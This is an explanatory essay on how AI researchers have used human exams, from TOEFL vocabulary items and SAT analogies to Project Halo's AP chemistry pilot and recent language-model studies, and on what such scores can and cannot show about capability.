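# AI systems and human exams: what decades of test-passing projects showed about capability claims

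## What an exam score means for a person, and why AI researchers adopted exams

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have tested their systems with exams written for people since the 1960s. Since the 1990s, the tests have included English vocabulary tests, school science exams, a television quiz show, university entrance exams, and the licensing exams for lawyers and doctors. A good result usually comes with a broader claim, such as that the system understands science or can reason about law. This is a capability claim, a statement about a whole kind of task based on a score from one set of questions. Universities and employers also infer ability from scores when they admit or hire people on exam results. They have reasonable grounds for doing so, but not all of those grounds apply to a computer program.

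### A small sample of a large skill

*Measuring Up* (Koretz, 2008) gives the example of a magazine that wants interns with strong vocabularies. *A Solution to Plato's Problem* (Landauer and Dumais, 1997) collects estimates that a high-school graduate knows between 40,000 and 100,000 words. An ordinary vocabulary test has about 40, so it covers at most a thousandth of a graduate's vocabulary. The tester leaves out words like "vilipend", which almost nobody knows, and "carpet", which almost everybody knows, and keeps words like "feckless", which only some applicants know. The magazine doesn't need interns who know "feckless" in particular. The word is useful on the test because a person who knows it probably learned it by reading, and the same reading will have taught them many other words.

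Specialists use the term "construct" for what a test is meant to measure, which here is the size of a vocabulary. Validity is how far the evidence supports the conclusion someone draws from a score. Koretz insists that validity is a property of conclusions, never of tests. For example, a good final exam in statistics supports the conclusion that a student has mastered basic statistics, but gives little support to a conclusion about mathematics in general. So even if an exam has long supported valid conclusions about students, a conclusion about a machine needs its own evidence.

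Interpreting a person's exam score relies partly on ordinary knowledge that the exam doesn't test. *A Survey of Question Answering for Math and Science Problem* (Bhattacharya, 2017) reproduces a question from the New York school science exams about a student whose bicycle goes faster on a smooth road than on a rough one. The candidate has to choose "less friction" from four options. The examiners don't check whether the candidate knows that the bicycle and rider move together, or that a rough road shakes the handlebars, because every child who takes the exam knows such things and questions about them wouldn't distinguish one child from another. A child who answers correctly therefore also has a great deal of untested knowledge, while a program that answers correctly may have none of it. The computer scientist Ernest Davis later started from this difference when he argued against using these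 exams on machines.

Even for people, preparation can make a test score a poor measure of the skill the test samples. Koretz imagines someone who stops each applicant on the way to the magazine's test and teaches them the 40 words on it. Scores rise but vocabularies hardly change, so the magazine ends up hiring the applicants who paid attention to the lesson. The equivalent problem for AI systems is contamination, which occurs when test questions or their answers appear in the data a system learned from. The usual defence is held-out questions, which the builders keep away from the system until the test.

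Koretz also describes coaching in exam technique, such as teaching students to eliminate wrong options when they cannot work out the right one. A student who does this with equations will know less about equations than the score suggests. This is a shortcut, a way of getting the right answer without the ability the question was written to test. Keeping the questions secret does not prevent shortcuts, because they work just as well on questions the candidate has never seen.

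Many reports of exam results give a percentile, the share of a stated comparison group that scored below a given result. Definitions differ over ties. The most common method counts half of the people with the same score, according to the *Glossary of Standardized Testing Terms* from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which produces many of the large American tests. ETS warns that percentiles are comparable only when they refer to the same group of people taking the same test. It also warns that equal differences in percentile don't represent equal differences in performance. The difference in performance between the 90th and 95th percentiles is nearly always larger than the difference between the 45th and 55th.

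### Correcting for guessing

A candidate who knows nothing will still get about a quarter of the answers right on a test with four options per question. The standard correction starts from a simple model. The candidate knows the answers to some share of the questions and picks at random on the rest, so that

score = known share + (1 − known share) / 4

Solving for the known share gives

known share = (score − 0.25) / 0.75

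A score of 60% then becomes 0.35 / 0.75, or about 47%. On a test of 100 questions, this means the candidate knows 47 answers, guesses at the other 53, and gets about 13 of those right by luck. Taking off a third of a point for each wrong answer gives the same result. The SAT, the American college entrance exam, had five options per question and took off a quarter of a point for each wrong answer until its redesign dropped the penalty, as Education Week (2014) reported.

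The correction matters most for low scores. A raw score of 37% looks like knowledge of more than a third of the material, but the formula lowers it to 16%.

Real candidates rarely fit the assumption that people either know an answer or guess at random, which Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called "usually totally implausible". An older ETS review, *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions*, lists partial knowledge and the ability to eliminate options among the things that weaken it. For example, a candidate who can rule out two of the four options on every question and guesses between the other two will average 50%. The formula then estimates that the candidate knows 33% of the answers, although the candidate knows none. Lord still preferred the corrected score to a plain count of right answers, on a different and weaker assumption.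 It makes sense to use the formula to correct for blind luck, but it does not correct for shortcuts, which do better than luck.

### The first programs to take human tests

A program called Argus solved word analogies in 1965, but only those its programmer had anticipated. This changed when programs began to learn from ordinary text. Landauer, a psychologist, and Dumais, an information scientist, obtained 80 retired questions from the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL), which foreign students take when applying to American universities. Each question gives a word and four alternatives, and the candidate picks the one nearest in meaning. For "levied", the choices are "imposed", "believed", "requested" and "correlated".

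Their method, latent semantic analysis, starts from a table with a row for each of 60,768 words and a column for each of 30,473 encyclopedia articles. Each cell records how often the word occurs in the article, adjusted so that words spread evenly across the articles count for less. A mathematical technique then compresses each row to about 300 numbers, so that words used in similar contexts have similar numbers even if they never occur in the same article. For each TOEFL question, the program picks the alternative whose numbers are closest to the given word's.

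Landauer and Dumais's model scored 64.4%. A large sample of applicants from non-English-speaking countries had averaged 64.5% on the same questions, and the researchers had heard that this average was good enough for admission to many universities. Corrected for guessing, the two scores are 52.5% and 52.7%.

The scores match almost exactly, but they support very different conclusions about the applicant and the program. An applicant with that score can presumably follow a simple lecture. The program discarded word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" were the same input to it. Landauer and Dumais acknowledged this limitation and claimed only that the program had knowledge of similarity between words. They offered two readings of the result. The cautious one is that the statistics of word use contain much of the information needed to answer a vocabulary test. The bolder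 one is that people learn meanings by a similar mechanism. Because the score is consistent with both, they needed other evidence to support the bolder reading, such as the rate at which the program and schoolchildren gained vocabulary from the same amount of text.

The cautious reading soon looked more plausible. In *Mining the Web for Synonyms* (2001), Turney tested a short program on the same 80 questions. The program did little more than query AltaVista, a search engine of the time. To score "imposed" as a synonym for "levied", it counted the pages where the two words appeared within ten words of each other and divided by the number of pages containing "imposed". It scored the other alternatives the same way. A refinement excluded pages with "not" near either word, because opposites such as "big" and "small" appear together as often as synonyms do. This version got 73.75%, well above the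 average applicant. By 2003 a combination of several methods had reached 97.5%.

Researchers also relied too heavily on the 80 questions. Landauer and Dumais tried many degrees of compression on them and reported the best result, so the questions were not strictly held out. They acknowledged in a footnote that this "takes some advantage of chance". The effect on the score is probably small, since a fairly broad range of settings around 300 did nearly as well. Turney checked the search-engine method on 50 questions from another source. The version that had scored 73.75% on the original 80 got 66%, and a version that also used a word from the surrounding sentence got 74%. In *New experiments in distributional representations of synonymy*, Freitag, Blume and colleagues (2005) doubted that results on so few items were statistically significant, and generated a similar test with thousands of questions.

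Word analogies from the SAT, such as "mason is to stone as carpenter is to wood", looked like a harder test because the candidate has to compare relations. In *Corpus-based Learning of Analogies and Semantic Relations*, Turney and Littman (2005) described the relation between two words by how often they occur in 128 short phrases, such as "traffic in the street". Their method chose the answer pair whose frequencies were most similar to those of the question pair. It got 47% of 374 five-option questions right, compared with 20% for random guessing.

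Turney and Littman gave a human average of 57% for comparison, but no group of students had answered those 374 questions. They estimated the figure by converting the mean verbal SAT score of college-bound seniors into a share of correct answers, assuming that analogies are about as hard as the rest of the verbal section. The same conversion put the program at roughly the 29th percentile. They also tested the program without the five options, making it choose from a pool of 369 word pairs. Its first choice was then the official answer only 8.4% of the time, so much of the 47% score depended on being given just five options. The 8.4% is still some thirty times the rate of chance, and a few of the "errors" were good analogies, such as aluminum and metal for barley and grain.

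An improved method scored 56%. In *Similarity of Semantic Relations*, Turney called this statistically equivalent to the human average. *Human-Level Performance on Word Analogy Questions by Latent Relational Analysis*, which describes the same method, gives a 95% confidence interval of 51.2% to 61.5%. The method scored 51.0% on one subset of 100 questions and 59.4% on another. "Human-level" here means that 374 questions were too few to show a difference between the method's score and an estimated human average.

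Unlike these projects, Bringsjord and Schimanski's *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2003) proposed that passing tests was what AI is about. It defined the field as the building of systems that perform at least solidly on all established, validated tests of intelligence and mental ability. Bringsjord and Schimanski called this Psychometric AI, after psychometrics, the science of measuring minds. Besides IQ tests, they included tests of mechanical skill and of creativity, such as one that asks for unusual uses of a tin can. They favored tests because a test has a clear beginning and end and produces a result, whereas the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a human in conversation, was too far out of reach to give engineers a target.

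Bringsjord and Schimanski expected that a system able to pass established tests would be capable of much else "as a welcome side-effect". Their case depends on this assumption, and they defended it by pointing out that psychologists had carefully validated the tests, though that validation was done on people. To the older objection that a machine would need special preparation for each test, they replied that such preparation would fail against a broad enough battery of tests. Their own robot, PERI, had solved the block-arranging part of a standard intelligence test with an algorithm for block puzzles, and they had moved on to the part in which the candidate puts pictures in order. Working through a battery one part at a time is hard to distinguish from the special preparation that the objection described.

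### Why exams were convenient

Most researchers who used exams had more practical reasons. Somebody else writes the questions, so the builders of a system cannot shape the task to suit it and do not have to write a test themselves. ETS supplied the TOEFL items together with the results of human candidates. Turney and Littman assembled their 374 analogies from published SAT papers, guidebooks and websites. Researchers can also score the answers by comparing letters, without a panel of judges. However, questions that researchers can find on the web can also end up in the training data of a system that learns from the web. This mattered little while programs learned from an encyclopedia.

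School exams also include questions of varying difficulty. In *Elementary School Science and Math Tests as a Driver for AI*, Clark (2015) argued that many of the questions require a sophisticated understanding of language and the world, while others are easy enough to reward partial progress. The New York exams include a question that a system can answer by searching text, which asks which of four objects conducts electricity best (an iron nail), as well as the harder question about the bicycle and the road. Clark wanted a target that would advance research. An exam can serve that purpose well even if passing it proves rather little about a system's abilities, but once a system passes, it is easy to confuse the exam's use as a research target with its use as evidence of ability.

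Exams are also familiar to the public, since nearly everyone has sat them. Bhattacharya remarks that schools and employers judge people by their answers so consistently that it can seem the only way to measure intelligence. Newspaper readers don't know what a gain on a technical benchmark means, but they know, or think they know, what it means to pass eighth-grade science.

### The projects that followed

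- Early 2000s: Project Halo, paid for by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's company Vulcan, sets chemistry exam questions for systems built on hand-coded knowledge.
- 2011: IBM enters its Watson system in the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*
- 2011: Japan's National Institute of Informatics starts the Todai Robot Project, aimed at the entrance exam of the University of Tokyo.
- 2015: Clark, at the Allen Institute for AI, invites other researchers to join the institute's Aristo project in tackling school science exams.
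- Mid-2010s: Chinese teams take on the gaokao, the national university entrance exam.
- From about 2022: researchers and companies give bar and medical licensing exams to language models, neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict words.
- Mid-2020s: exam-style questions become part of dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether an AI system could help someone cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

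## The argument over whether a human exam can measure a machine

By the mid-2010s, researchers disagreed about what a machine would show by passing a human exam. In *My Computer Is an Honor Student*, Clark and Etzioni (2016) argued that exams written for people should be a key part of any measure of progress in AI. Ernest Davis, of New York University, had argued since 2014 that such exams test the wrong things. *AI Magazine* published both positions in the same issue in 2016.

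### The case for exams

Clark managed the Aristo project at the Allen Institute for AI and Etzioni ran the institute, so both had a stake in the argument. They treated the Turing test's weaknesses as well known and asked what should replace it. They reasoned that an intelligent machine should at least be able to answer a wide variety of questions, including complex ones, show common sense and knowledge of the world, and acquire new knowledge without someone entering it by hand. They thought a test of such a machine should give a clear measurement, include several levels of difficulty and resist tricks, and that school exams did all of this. A program's exam score can also rise from one year to the next, while the Turing test gives only a pass or fail.

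Clark and Etzioni wanted exams to be part of a larger set of tests, because exams leave out conversation and physical tasks. They did not claim that a program with good marks would be intelligent.

Much of Clark and Etzioni's case rests on the claim that the questions are so varied that they thought no simple shortcut would work for all of them. They admitted that a search engine could answer some questions, but others looked much harder to answer that way. In one problem, Sara's school won 5 basketball games and lost 3, and the candidate has to say how many it played. In another, John had 8 balloons and lost 2, and the candidate has to say how many he has now. Both problems use the word "lost", but the first requires addition and the second subtraction, so a program has to represent what happened. Between 45% and 65% of the questions on the New York science exams also needed a diagram.

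### What "any fool knows"

*The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research* (Davis, 2014) begins with the point that examiners write for people, and so concentrate on what students find hard. A person who does well on the hard parts of a subject has probably mastered the rest, so examiners leave out what "any fool knows". For example, any fool knows that a watermelon doesn't fit into a sandwich bag and that folding it won't help, but that a piece cut from it could fit.

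A program may lack everyday knowledge even if it has learned formal science. Davis imagined a program that could manipulate the equations of general relativity but had no idea how things work in the ordinary world. If such a program passed a physics exam, one could not infer that it also knew the easier material, as one usually can with a student.

One reply is that candidates need everyday knowledge as background even when no question asks for it directly. Davis checked this on a sample SAT physics test from Kaplan, a test-preparation company, because the real tests were not public. By his strict count, 8 of the 75 questions drew on real-world knowledge. He did not count a question about "a car" if the car could just as well have been "a mass", or questions that used pulleys or resistors only in their standard roles.

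Even among the eight, only one question drew on such knowledge in any depth. In it, a passenger in an airplane with the window shades closed hangs a ring from a chain and sees the chain point straight at the floor. The candidate must decide whether the plane could be at rest, moving steadily, speeding up or slowing down, which requires knowing how a cabin floor lies relative to the wings and what happens when someone holds up one end of a chain. A more typical question mentioned gas escaping from a soft-drink bottle, but a program could ignore the bottle and answer by matching the phrase "degree of disorder" to the law of entropy.

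This is one person's count on one sample test, and the New York fourth-grade exam gave a very different result. Davis agreed that practically all of its questions involved real-world knowledge, but he objected to their quality. One question listed noon temperatures of 42, 45, 48 and 51 on successive Wednesdays in March and asked for the next. The official answer is 54. A program that continues number sequences gets the mark, while one with knowledge of weather would reject the question as nonsense. Davis also thought the physics was wrong in a question Clark had praised, the one about the bicycle on the rough road. Once the tires grip, more friction hardly matters, and a rough road slows the rider mostly by shaking the bicycle up and down.

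Clark and Etzioni answered that exams test common sense indirectly. In one of their examples, a student gives two identical plants the same soil and water, then puts one near a sunny window and the other in a dark room. To answer that the experiment tests the effect of light, the candidate has to know that a plant near a window gets light and that a dark room has none.

Davis had already accepted that question as the kind he wanted. His follow-up, *How to Write Science Questions that Are Easy for People and Hard for Computers* (2016), conceded that exams sometimes test everyday knowledge implicitly, "but they do so only sporadically and with poor coverage". So the disagreement was largely about how much of this knowledge an exam covers.

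In their reply, Clark and Etzioni also assumed that a program needs the same knowledge as a person to reach the answer. They had some evidence for this, since methods based on word correlations did poorly on the plant question. But that evidence covered only the methods of the time, and a better program might reach the answer in a way nobody had tried. Researchers later looked for such methods with answer-only tests, which hide the question and show only the options.

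Davis proposed instead a test made of questions that people find easy. He described a school chemistry experiment that collects oxygen in an upside-down glass beaker, and asked what would change if the beaker had a hole in its base, or if all the equipment were made of stainless steel. With steel, the chemistry would be the same, but nobody could see the gas to measure it. Clark and Etzioni saw a risk in such tests too, because people who write questions about common sense will favor their own idea of it, while exams already contain a natural variety of problems.

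### The prediction that failed

In 2014 Davis also predicted that solving standardized science questions would "almost certainly" take major advances in how programs represent knowledge, reason and interpret diagrams. He wrote that the questions "cannot be solved using statistics over surface features", meaning patterns in the wording, such as how often two words occur together. Clark and Etzioni largely shared this expectation. They mentioned the view that existing data-driven techniques would be enough with more data and computing power, and said this would be "a startling result".

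Within a few years, *From F to A on the New York Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues) reported that modern language-processing methods had mastered the eighth-grade multiple-choice science questions. General-purpose language models then did well on much harder exams. *Alvorada-Bench* (Godoy, 2025) tested twenty models on 4,515 questions from five Brazilian university entrance exams, and the best got more than 94% right. On the 2024 edition of the national exam, the ENEM, all twenty beat the average student in humanities, natural sciences and languages, and the weakest model fell behind only in mathematics. Godoy warned that the exams are public and may be in the models' training data, so the scores are upper limits. The benchmark also left out questions with diagrams, so it doesn't test that part of Davis's prediction.

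Davis expected researchers to solve the problem of representing knowledge before their programs could pass, but they didn't have to. They trained large networks on a great deal of text. Learning to predict words may well force a large language model to represent some of what the words describe, and so to do more than gather statistics on surface features. One could defend Davis on that ground, but the representation would be a result of training, and researchers would not have had to work it out first.

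Some of his other forecasts were more cautious. One of his sample questions asked whether any of the dozen horses owned by a farmer who died more than 200 years ago might still be alive. In 2015 he knew of no program that could combine the facts needed to answer it, but he wrote that he would not be very surprised if programs could do so in ten years. His published questions are now a poor test because a model's web training data may include them.

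Davis wrongly predicted how hard the exams would be for machines, but that error doesn't settle the argument about validity. He also claimed that a pass would not show that a machine has the everyday knowledge the exams don't test, and this became a practical question only once machines began to pass. A model that learned from billions of sentences might have picked up that knowledge along with the science, or it might have answered the questions without it, and its score would be the same either way.

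### Do people and models find the same questions hard?

A person who can solve a hard problem can usually solve easier ones too. The same inference would work for models if the same questions were hard for them. Davis thought that what is difficult for people and what is difficult for AI systems are "extremely different, almost opposite". This part of the argument can be checked with data, and studies since then mostly show a partial match between the two that varies a great deal from test to test.

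The best evidence comes from exams for which researchers know how real candidates did on every question. Brazil's ENEM is one of them. Its authorities score candidates with item response theory, a set of statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each candidate on the same scale. The version used for the ENEM gives the probability of a right answer as

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

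Here θ is the candidate's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, a is how sharply the question separates strong candidates from weak ones, and c is the chance that a very weak candidate gets it right by guessing. If c is 0.2 and ability equals difficulty, the probability of a right answer is 0.2 + 0.8/2, or 60%. Two candidates with the same number of right answers can get different scores, because when someone misses easy questions and gets hard ones right, the formula attributes some of the hard ones to guessing.

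Taschetto and Fileto, in *Evaluating Large Language Models through Multidimensional Item Response Theory*, placed ten language models on this scale, using the official values for each question. Four of the models show how much the choice of questions matters:

| Model | Questions right | Ability (θ) | Mathematics questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 75.4% | 1.27 | 68.2% |
| GPT-4o | 74.9% | 1.73 | 29.6% |
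| DeepSeek V3 | 72.1% | 1.70 | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 63.1% | 1.20 | 20.5% |

DeepSeek R1's share of correct answers was 12 percentage points higher than GPT-4o Mini's, but their ability scores were almost the same. R1's ability score was also well below that of GPT-4o, which got slightly fewer questions right, probably because R1 missed questions that fairly weak students get right. The ability scores are rough, since the exam authority scores each subject separately and these figures combine all four. Taschetto and Fileto also cite a study of China's gaokao by Liu and colleagues, in which even the best models made unexpected errors on easier questions.

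People and models look slightly more alike when compared by whole subject. Taschetto and Fileto concluded that mathematics was the hardest area for both, and nine of their ten models did worst in it. But Locatelli, Miranda and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the Behavior of LLM Architectures*, published student results for the 2022 exam by socioeconomic status, and all eight groups did worse in natural sciences than in mathematics.

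Locatelli and colleagues also compared how students spread their answers over the five options with the probabilities that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a Brazilian model, MariTalk, assigned to those options. The models did not resemble any group of students. They came closest in mathematics and natural sciences, where they were less accurate and less confident, so their answers were more spread out. Those models are old now, but *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) found a related problem in 18 models on questions about reading, American history and economics. The larger models were far more confident than people. Adjusting their confidence made the answers more human-like, but not enough for the models to replace students in trials of new questions.

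Other studies compare the models' results with indirect measures of difficulty. In the largest, *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used the recorded answers of more than 4,000 language models for each of six benchmarks to calculate how hard each question was for the models. They then compared this with measures such as school grade, answer length and number of reasoning steps. The strongest correlation was 0.56, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, for answer length on a set of competition mathematics problems. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty on one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 on another. Most of the other correlations were close to zero.

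This evidence is weaker than it looks, because none of these measures records how often people get a question wrong. A ninth-grade question may be easy for ninth graders, and a long answer may be simple. Ratings made to measure difficulty do somewhat better. In *RIDE* (2025), 35 models answered 2,000 mathematics problems, and their accuracy fell as the human difficulty rating rose (correlation about −0.52).

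The pattern is also hard to see when a strong model gets nearly everything right. *From Test-taking to Cognitive Scaffolding* (2025) found no clear drop in models' accuracy as questions from the GRE, an American graduate admission test, became harder, although human accuracy falls significantly. The models may be unaffected by what makes the questions hard for people, or they may have been able to answer even the hard ones. As a test approaches saturation, the point at which leading systems score too high to be distinguished, they make too few errors to compare.

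*Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) similarly summarizes earlier work as showing that models can keep much of the human order of difficulty, but how much varies widely between subjects and tests. Models are also poor judges of that order. In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, Brant and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to estimate the difficulty of 1,031 ENEM questions, and the models systematically underestimated it relative to the official values.

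"Almost opposite" therefore overstates the difference, at least for language models. But a correlation of 0.5 is too weak to justify assuming, as a teacher would with a pupil, that a model that solves a hard equation can also solve easy ones. Someone testing a model should probably ask the easy ones as well.

### The argument in terms of construct validity

Davis wrote about two science exams. Researchers have since applied the same reasoning to language-model benchmarks in general, using terms from psychological testing. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well benchmark creators justify basing capability claims on scores. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences by keyword, screened the results with a language model and checked the remaining papers manually, which left 445 that introduced new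 benchmarks.

Twenty-nine specialists then coded each paper with a questionnaire. They recorded what the benchmark was supposed to measure and how its creators defined that, what tasks they chose and where the questions came from, how they scored the answers, and what evidence they offered for their conclusions. The main counts were:

- 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.
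- 38.2% took questions from human exams or other existing sources.
- 12.3% chose their questions entirely by convenience, using whatever data sets were at hand, and another 27.0% did so in part.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
- 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.
- 53.4% gave some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

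The last figure is generous, because the reviewers accepted not only data but also arguments, such as a suggestion that the design captured what users want. The coding also involved judgment, and two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review measures how well researchers support their claims, so a benchmark with no validity evidence could still be a good one.

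One of the review's examples closely resembles Davis's point. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. This is sensible for students, but a language model may solve such problems and still fail with larger numbers, and its AIME score wouldn't show this. Similarly, examiners have little reason to ask the same question in several wordings, although small changes of wording can alter a language model's answer.

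Kearns, the review's second author, later tried to measure construct validity numerically in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025), an Oxford master's thesis. When people who do well on one test also do well on others, psychologists may infer a shared ability. Language models show the same pattern, but Kearns argues that the inference is less safe for them because larger models tend to do better on almost everything, so the apparent shared ability may be little more than a measure of size. Psychologists' statistical methods for extracting abilities from test scores ignore size. A rival method from computer science uses scaling laws, which describe how performance improves as models grow, but it ignores errors in the scores.

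Kearns combined the two in a "structured capabilities model". In it, a language model's size influences a small number of underlying capabilities, and these capabilities produce the test scores, with some error:

size → capabilities → scores + measurement error

Kearns fitted this model and its two rivals to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of test scores. The model fit better than the psychologists' method on measures that penalize unnecessary complexity, and it removed a dominant factor that seemed to stand for size. It also predicted scores on tests left out of the fitting more accurately than the scaling-law method did. So benchmark scores contain information about more than the particular questions asked. However, the tests left out were also benchmarks. If the same shortcut works on many benchmarks, or the same kind of contamination affects them, a researcher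 using this model could mistake the effect for a capability.

### Predicting performance without human-like understanding

These results support a reply to Davis that doesn't depend on how a machine reaches its answers. A company choosing a model to sort customer letters can use exam scores if the models with higher scores also sort letters better, even if none of them understands the letters as a clerk does. Testing specialists use the term predictive validity for how well a test predicts later performance.

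The reply is sound, but evidence about students cannot support it. That requires comparing machines' scores with machines' performance on each kind of task that matters. Scores that predicted performance well for models whose builders had ignored the exam may also predict it badly for the next generation, if developers start to aim at the exam. Davis warned that poor questions would tempt researchers to build "good test-takers, rather than good physical reasoners", much as Koretz's applicants could learn the 40 words on the vocabulary test without improving their vocabularies.

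Only 31.2% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed made the necessary comparison with a more realistic setting, and such a setting may still differ from actual work.

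## Project reports: Project Halo's chemistry exam and Watson's quiz show

In the 2000s, two projects attempted tests much harder than vocabulary questions. Project Halo built programs to answer college-level chemistry questions, and IBM built Watson to play the quiz show *Jeopardy!* against its champions. Both achieved scores comparable to those of humans. Their builders also published enough detail to show how each test's format helped the machine.

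### Encoding 70 pages of chemistry

Paul Allen's company Vulcan wanted to build a "Digital Aristotle", a program that would hold much of the world's scientific knowledge and answer new questions about it. In 2002 it started a six-month pilot meant to measure what existing technology could do. The three teams were Cycorp, from Texas; Ontoprise, from Germany; and a group from SRI International, a Californian research institute, working with the University of Texas and Boeing. UT-Austin's *Intelligent, Knowledgeable Systems* describes the task as building, in four months and with no further research, a knowledge base that could do well on an Advanced Placement (AP) chemistry exam, which American high-school students take to earn college credit.

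Vulcan limited the syllabus to 70 pages of a college textbook, covering quantities in chemical reactions, reactions in water, and equilibrium. Barker, Chaudhri and colleagues (2004) explained in *A Question-Answering System for AP Chemistry* that this material needs complex reasoning but hardly any reasoning about space or uncertainty. It also needs few diagrams, which was one reason for preferring chemistry to physics.

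All three teams wrote the content of those pages as rules in formal logic, which a program can combine to derive answers it wasn't given. According to Barker and colleagues, the SRI team had chemists condense the 70 pages into a 35-page list of terms and laws. Knowledge engineers, who specialize in writing such rules, then encoded about 150 laws and 65 terms, and another engineer wrote the English for the explanations. All of this took about 28 person-months. Semantic MediaWiki's *Project Halo* gives the cost as $10,000 per page, or about $700,000 for each team's version of the 70 pages. At that rate, a 1,000-page textbook would cost $10 million.

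### Who translated the questions

After four months Vulcan locked the finished systems on its own computers and released an exam of 100 new questions. The programs couldn't read English, so each team had two weeks to translate the questions into its own formal language. A panel of specialists compared the translations with the original wording, and Vulcan's staff then ran the translated questions through the systems.

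One multiple-choice question says that someone mixes solutions of nickel nitrate and sodium hydroxide, and asks which of five statements is true. In simplified form, the SRI team's translation began like this:

- There is a reaction R.
- The raw materials of R are nickel nitrate and sodium hydroxide.
- The result of R is unknown.
- If the result includes no precipitate, the answer is (a).
- If the result includes sodium nitrate, and sodium nitrate is a precipitate, the answer is (b).

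The remaining options followed in the same way. A precipitate is a solid that forms in a solution.

The program first matched the raw materials to its definition of an ionic compound, which has a positive and a negative part. It then matched the reaction to its definition of a metathesis reaction, in which two ionic compounds exchange partners. The rule for such reactions gave nickel hydroxide and sodium nitrate as the products. A table from the textbook listed nickel hydroxide as insoluble, and the program defined a precipitate as an insoluble product of a reaction, so its answer was (d), that nickel hydroxide will precipitate.

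The program derived this answer from general rules, but the engineers had already done part of the student's work. In the pilot, the person who translated the question into logic decided what each option meant. Option (c) states that nickel hydroxide and sodium nitrate "will be produced", and the program's explanation names those two products. A student has to work out why the examiner wants (d) anyway, presumably because sodium nitrate stays dissolved as separate ions.

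The panel's check limited how much the translators could help. Another question asked about the difference between the 3 in HNO₃ and a 3 in front of the formula. The SRI system treated these as different concepts but could not describe how they differed. Barker and colleagues thought a cleverly written query might have produced the answer in some such cases, but might also have broken the rule that translations be faithful to the English.

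### Grades and failures

Three chemistry professors graded the results. They divided the exam into 168 parts and gave each part 0, half a point or a full point for correctness, and the same again for the explanation. Barker and colleagues reported these averages:

| Team | Correctness | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| SRI, Texas and Boeing | 49% | 36% |
| Ontoprise | 44% | 32% |
| Cycorp | 37% | 24% |

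The SRI system scored 70% on the multiple-choice questions, 42% on questions that needed a worked answer and 35% on the free-form questions, which Vulcan had designed to be too hard. Its total score therefore depended a good deal on the mix of questions.

Barker and colleagues equated 49% with a 3 on the AP's scale of 1 to 5, enough for course credit at many top universities. The average human score was 2.82. They described the comparison as approximate because the pilot covered only part of the syllabus, used imitations of AP questions for copyright reasons, and deducted no marks for wrong answers. The translation matters at least as much as any of these limits, since the human candidates had to read the questions themselves. Answering questions on 70 selected pages, after someone has restated each one in terms of the right concepts, does not show the same ability as passing the whole exam.

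Vulcan required explanations partly to verify that the programs were reasoning. A printed explanation showed which rules a program had used, but SRI's engineers had written their program's sentences in advance and attached them to the rules. The program printed a sentence when it applied the matching rule, and it did not check that the English agreed with the logic. Cycorp's program composed its own sentences from the logic, and the professors liked them least. Some of its explanations ran to more than 16 pages.

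The three teams developed a shared classification to study the failures. Friedland, Allen and colleagues (2004) wrote in *Towards a Quantitative Platform Independent Analysis of Knowledge Systems* that it was meant to cover as many types of failure as possible, separate them clearly, and suggest repairs. When the teams applied it, they found some categories too coarse or too vague. Still, they used it to look for the causes of wrong answers inside the programs, which an examiner's marks don't record.

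Unlike a student's errors, many of the errors reflected gaps in someone else's knowledge, that of the engineers who wrote the rules. SRI's knowledge engineers wrote a rule that only positively charged ions can be Lewis acids, which any chemist would have recognized as false. They also assumed that certain questions were always about chemicals in solution, but one was about a chemical heated to 300°C. Semantic MediaWiki's account attributes the failures mainly to the engineers' poor understanding of chemistry.

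Other failures came from what the systems could not do. One question that defeated all three asked for the acidity of a very dilute solution of phenol, a weak acid, and whether the result was acceptable. The usual shortcut for weak acids multiplies the acid's equilibrium constant by its concentration and takes the square root:

hydrogen ion concentration = √(1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 1 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁸

This gives a pH of about 7.4, which is slightly alkaline. Adding an acid to pure water can't make it alkaline, so the result must be wrong. The shortcut ignores the hydrogen ions that water itself supplies, which here outnumber those from the acid. To answer the whole question, a candidate has to notice that a method applied correctly has given an absurd result. The three systems had rules for calculating pH but could not examine their own methods in this way.

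Ontoprise's results also gave some evidence of how much practice questions helped. Vulcan had released 50 of them at the start. Ontoprise encoded the textbook before looking at them, and the first version of its system could handle about 30%. The engineers then revised the system until it could handle about 70%. On the exam, it got 44% of the points for correctness. The two question sets may have differed in difficulty, but a drop that large is a good reason to use held-out questions, as Vulcan did.

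### AURA: experts enter the knowledge themselves

Because knowledge engineers were expensive and made chemistry mistakes, Vulcan next paid for tools that would let scientists enter knowledge directly. SRI, the University of Texas and Boeing built the resulting system, AURA. *Project Halo Update* (Gunning, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2010) describes its design and its tests in physics, chemistry and biology.

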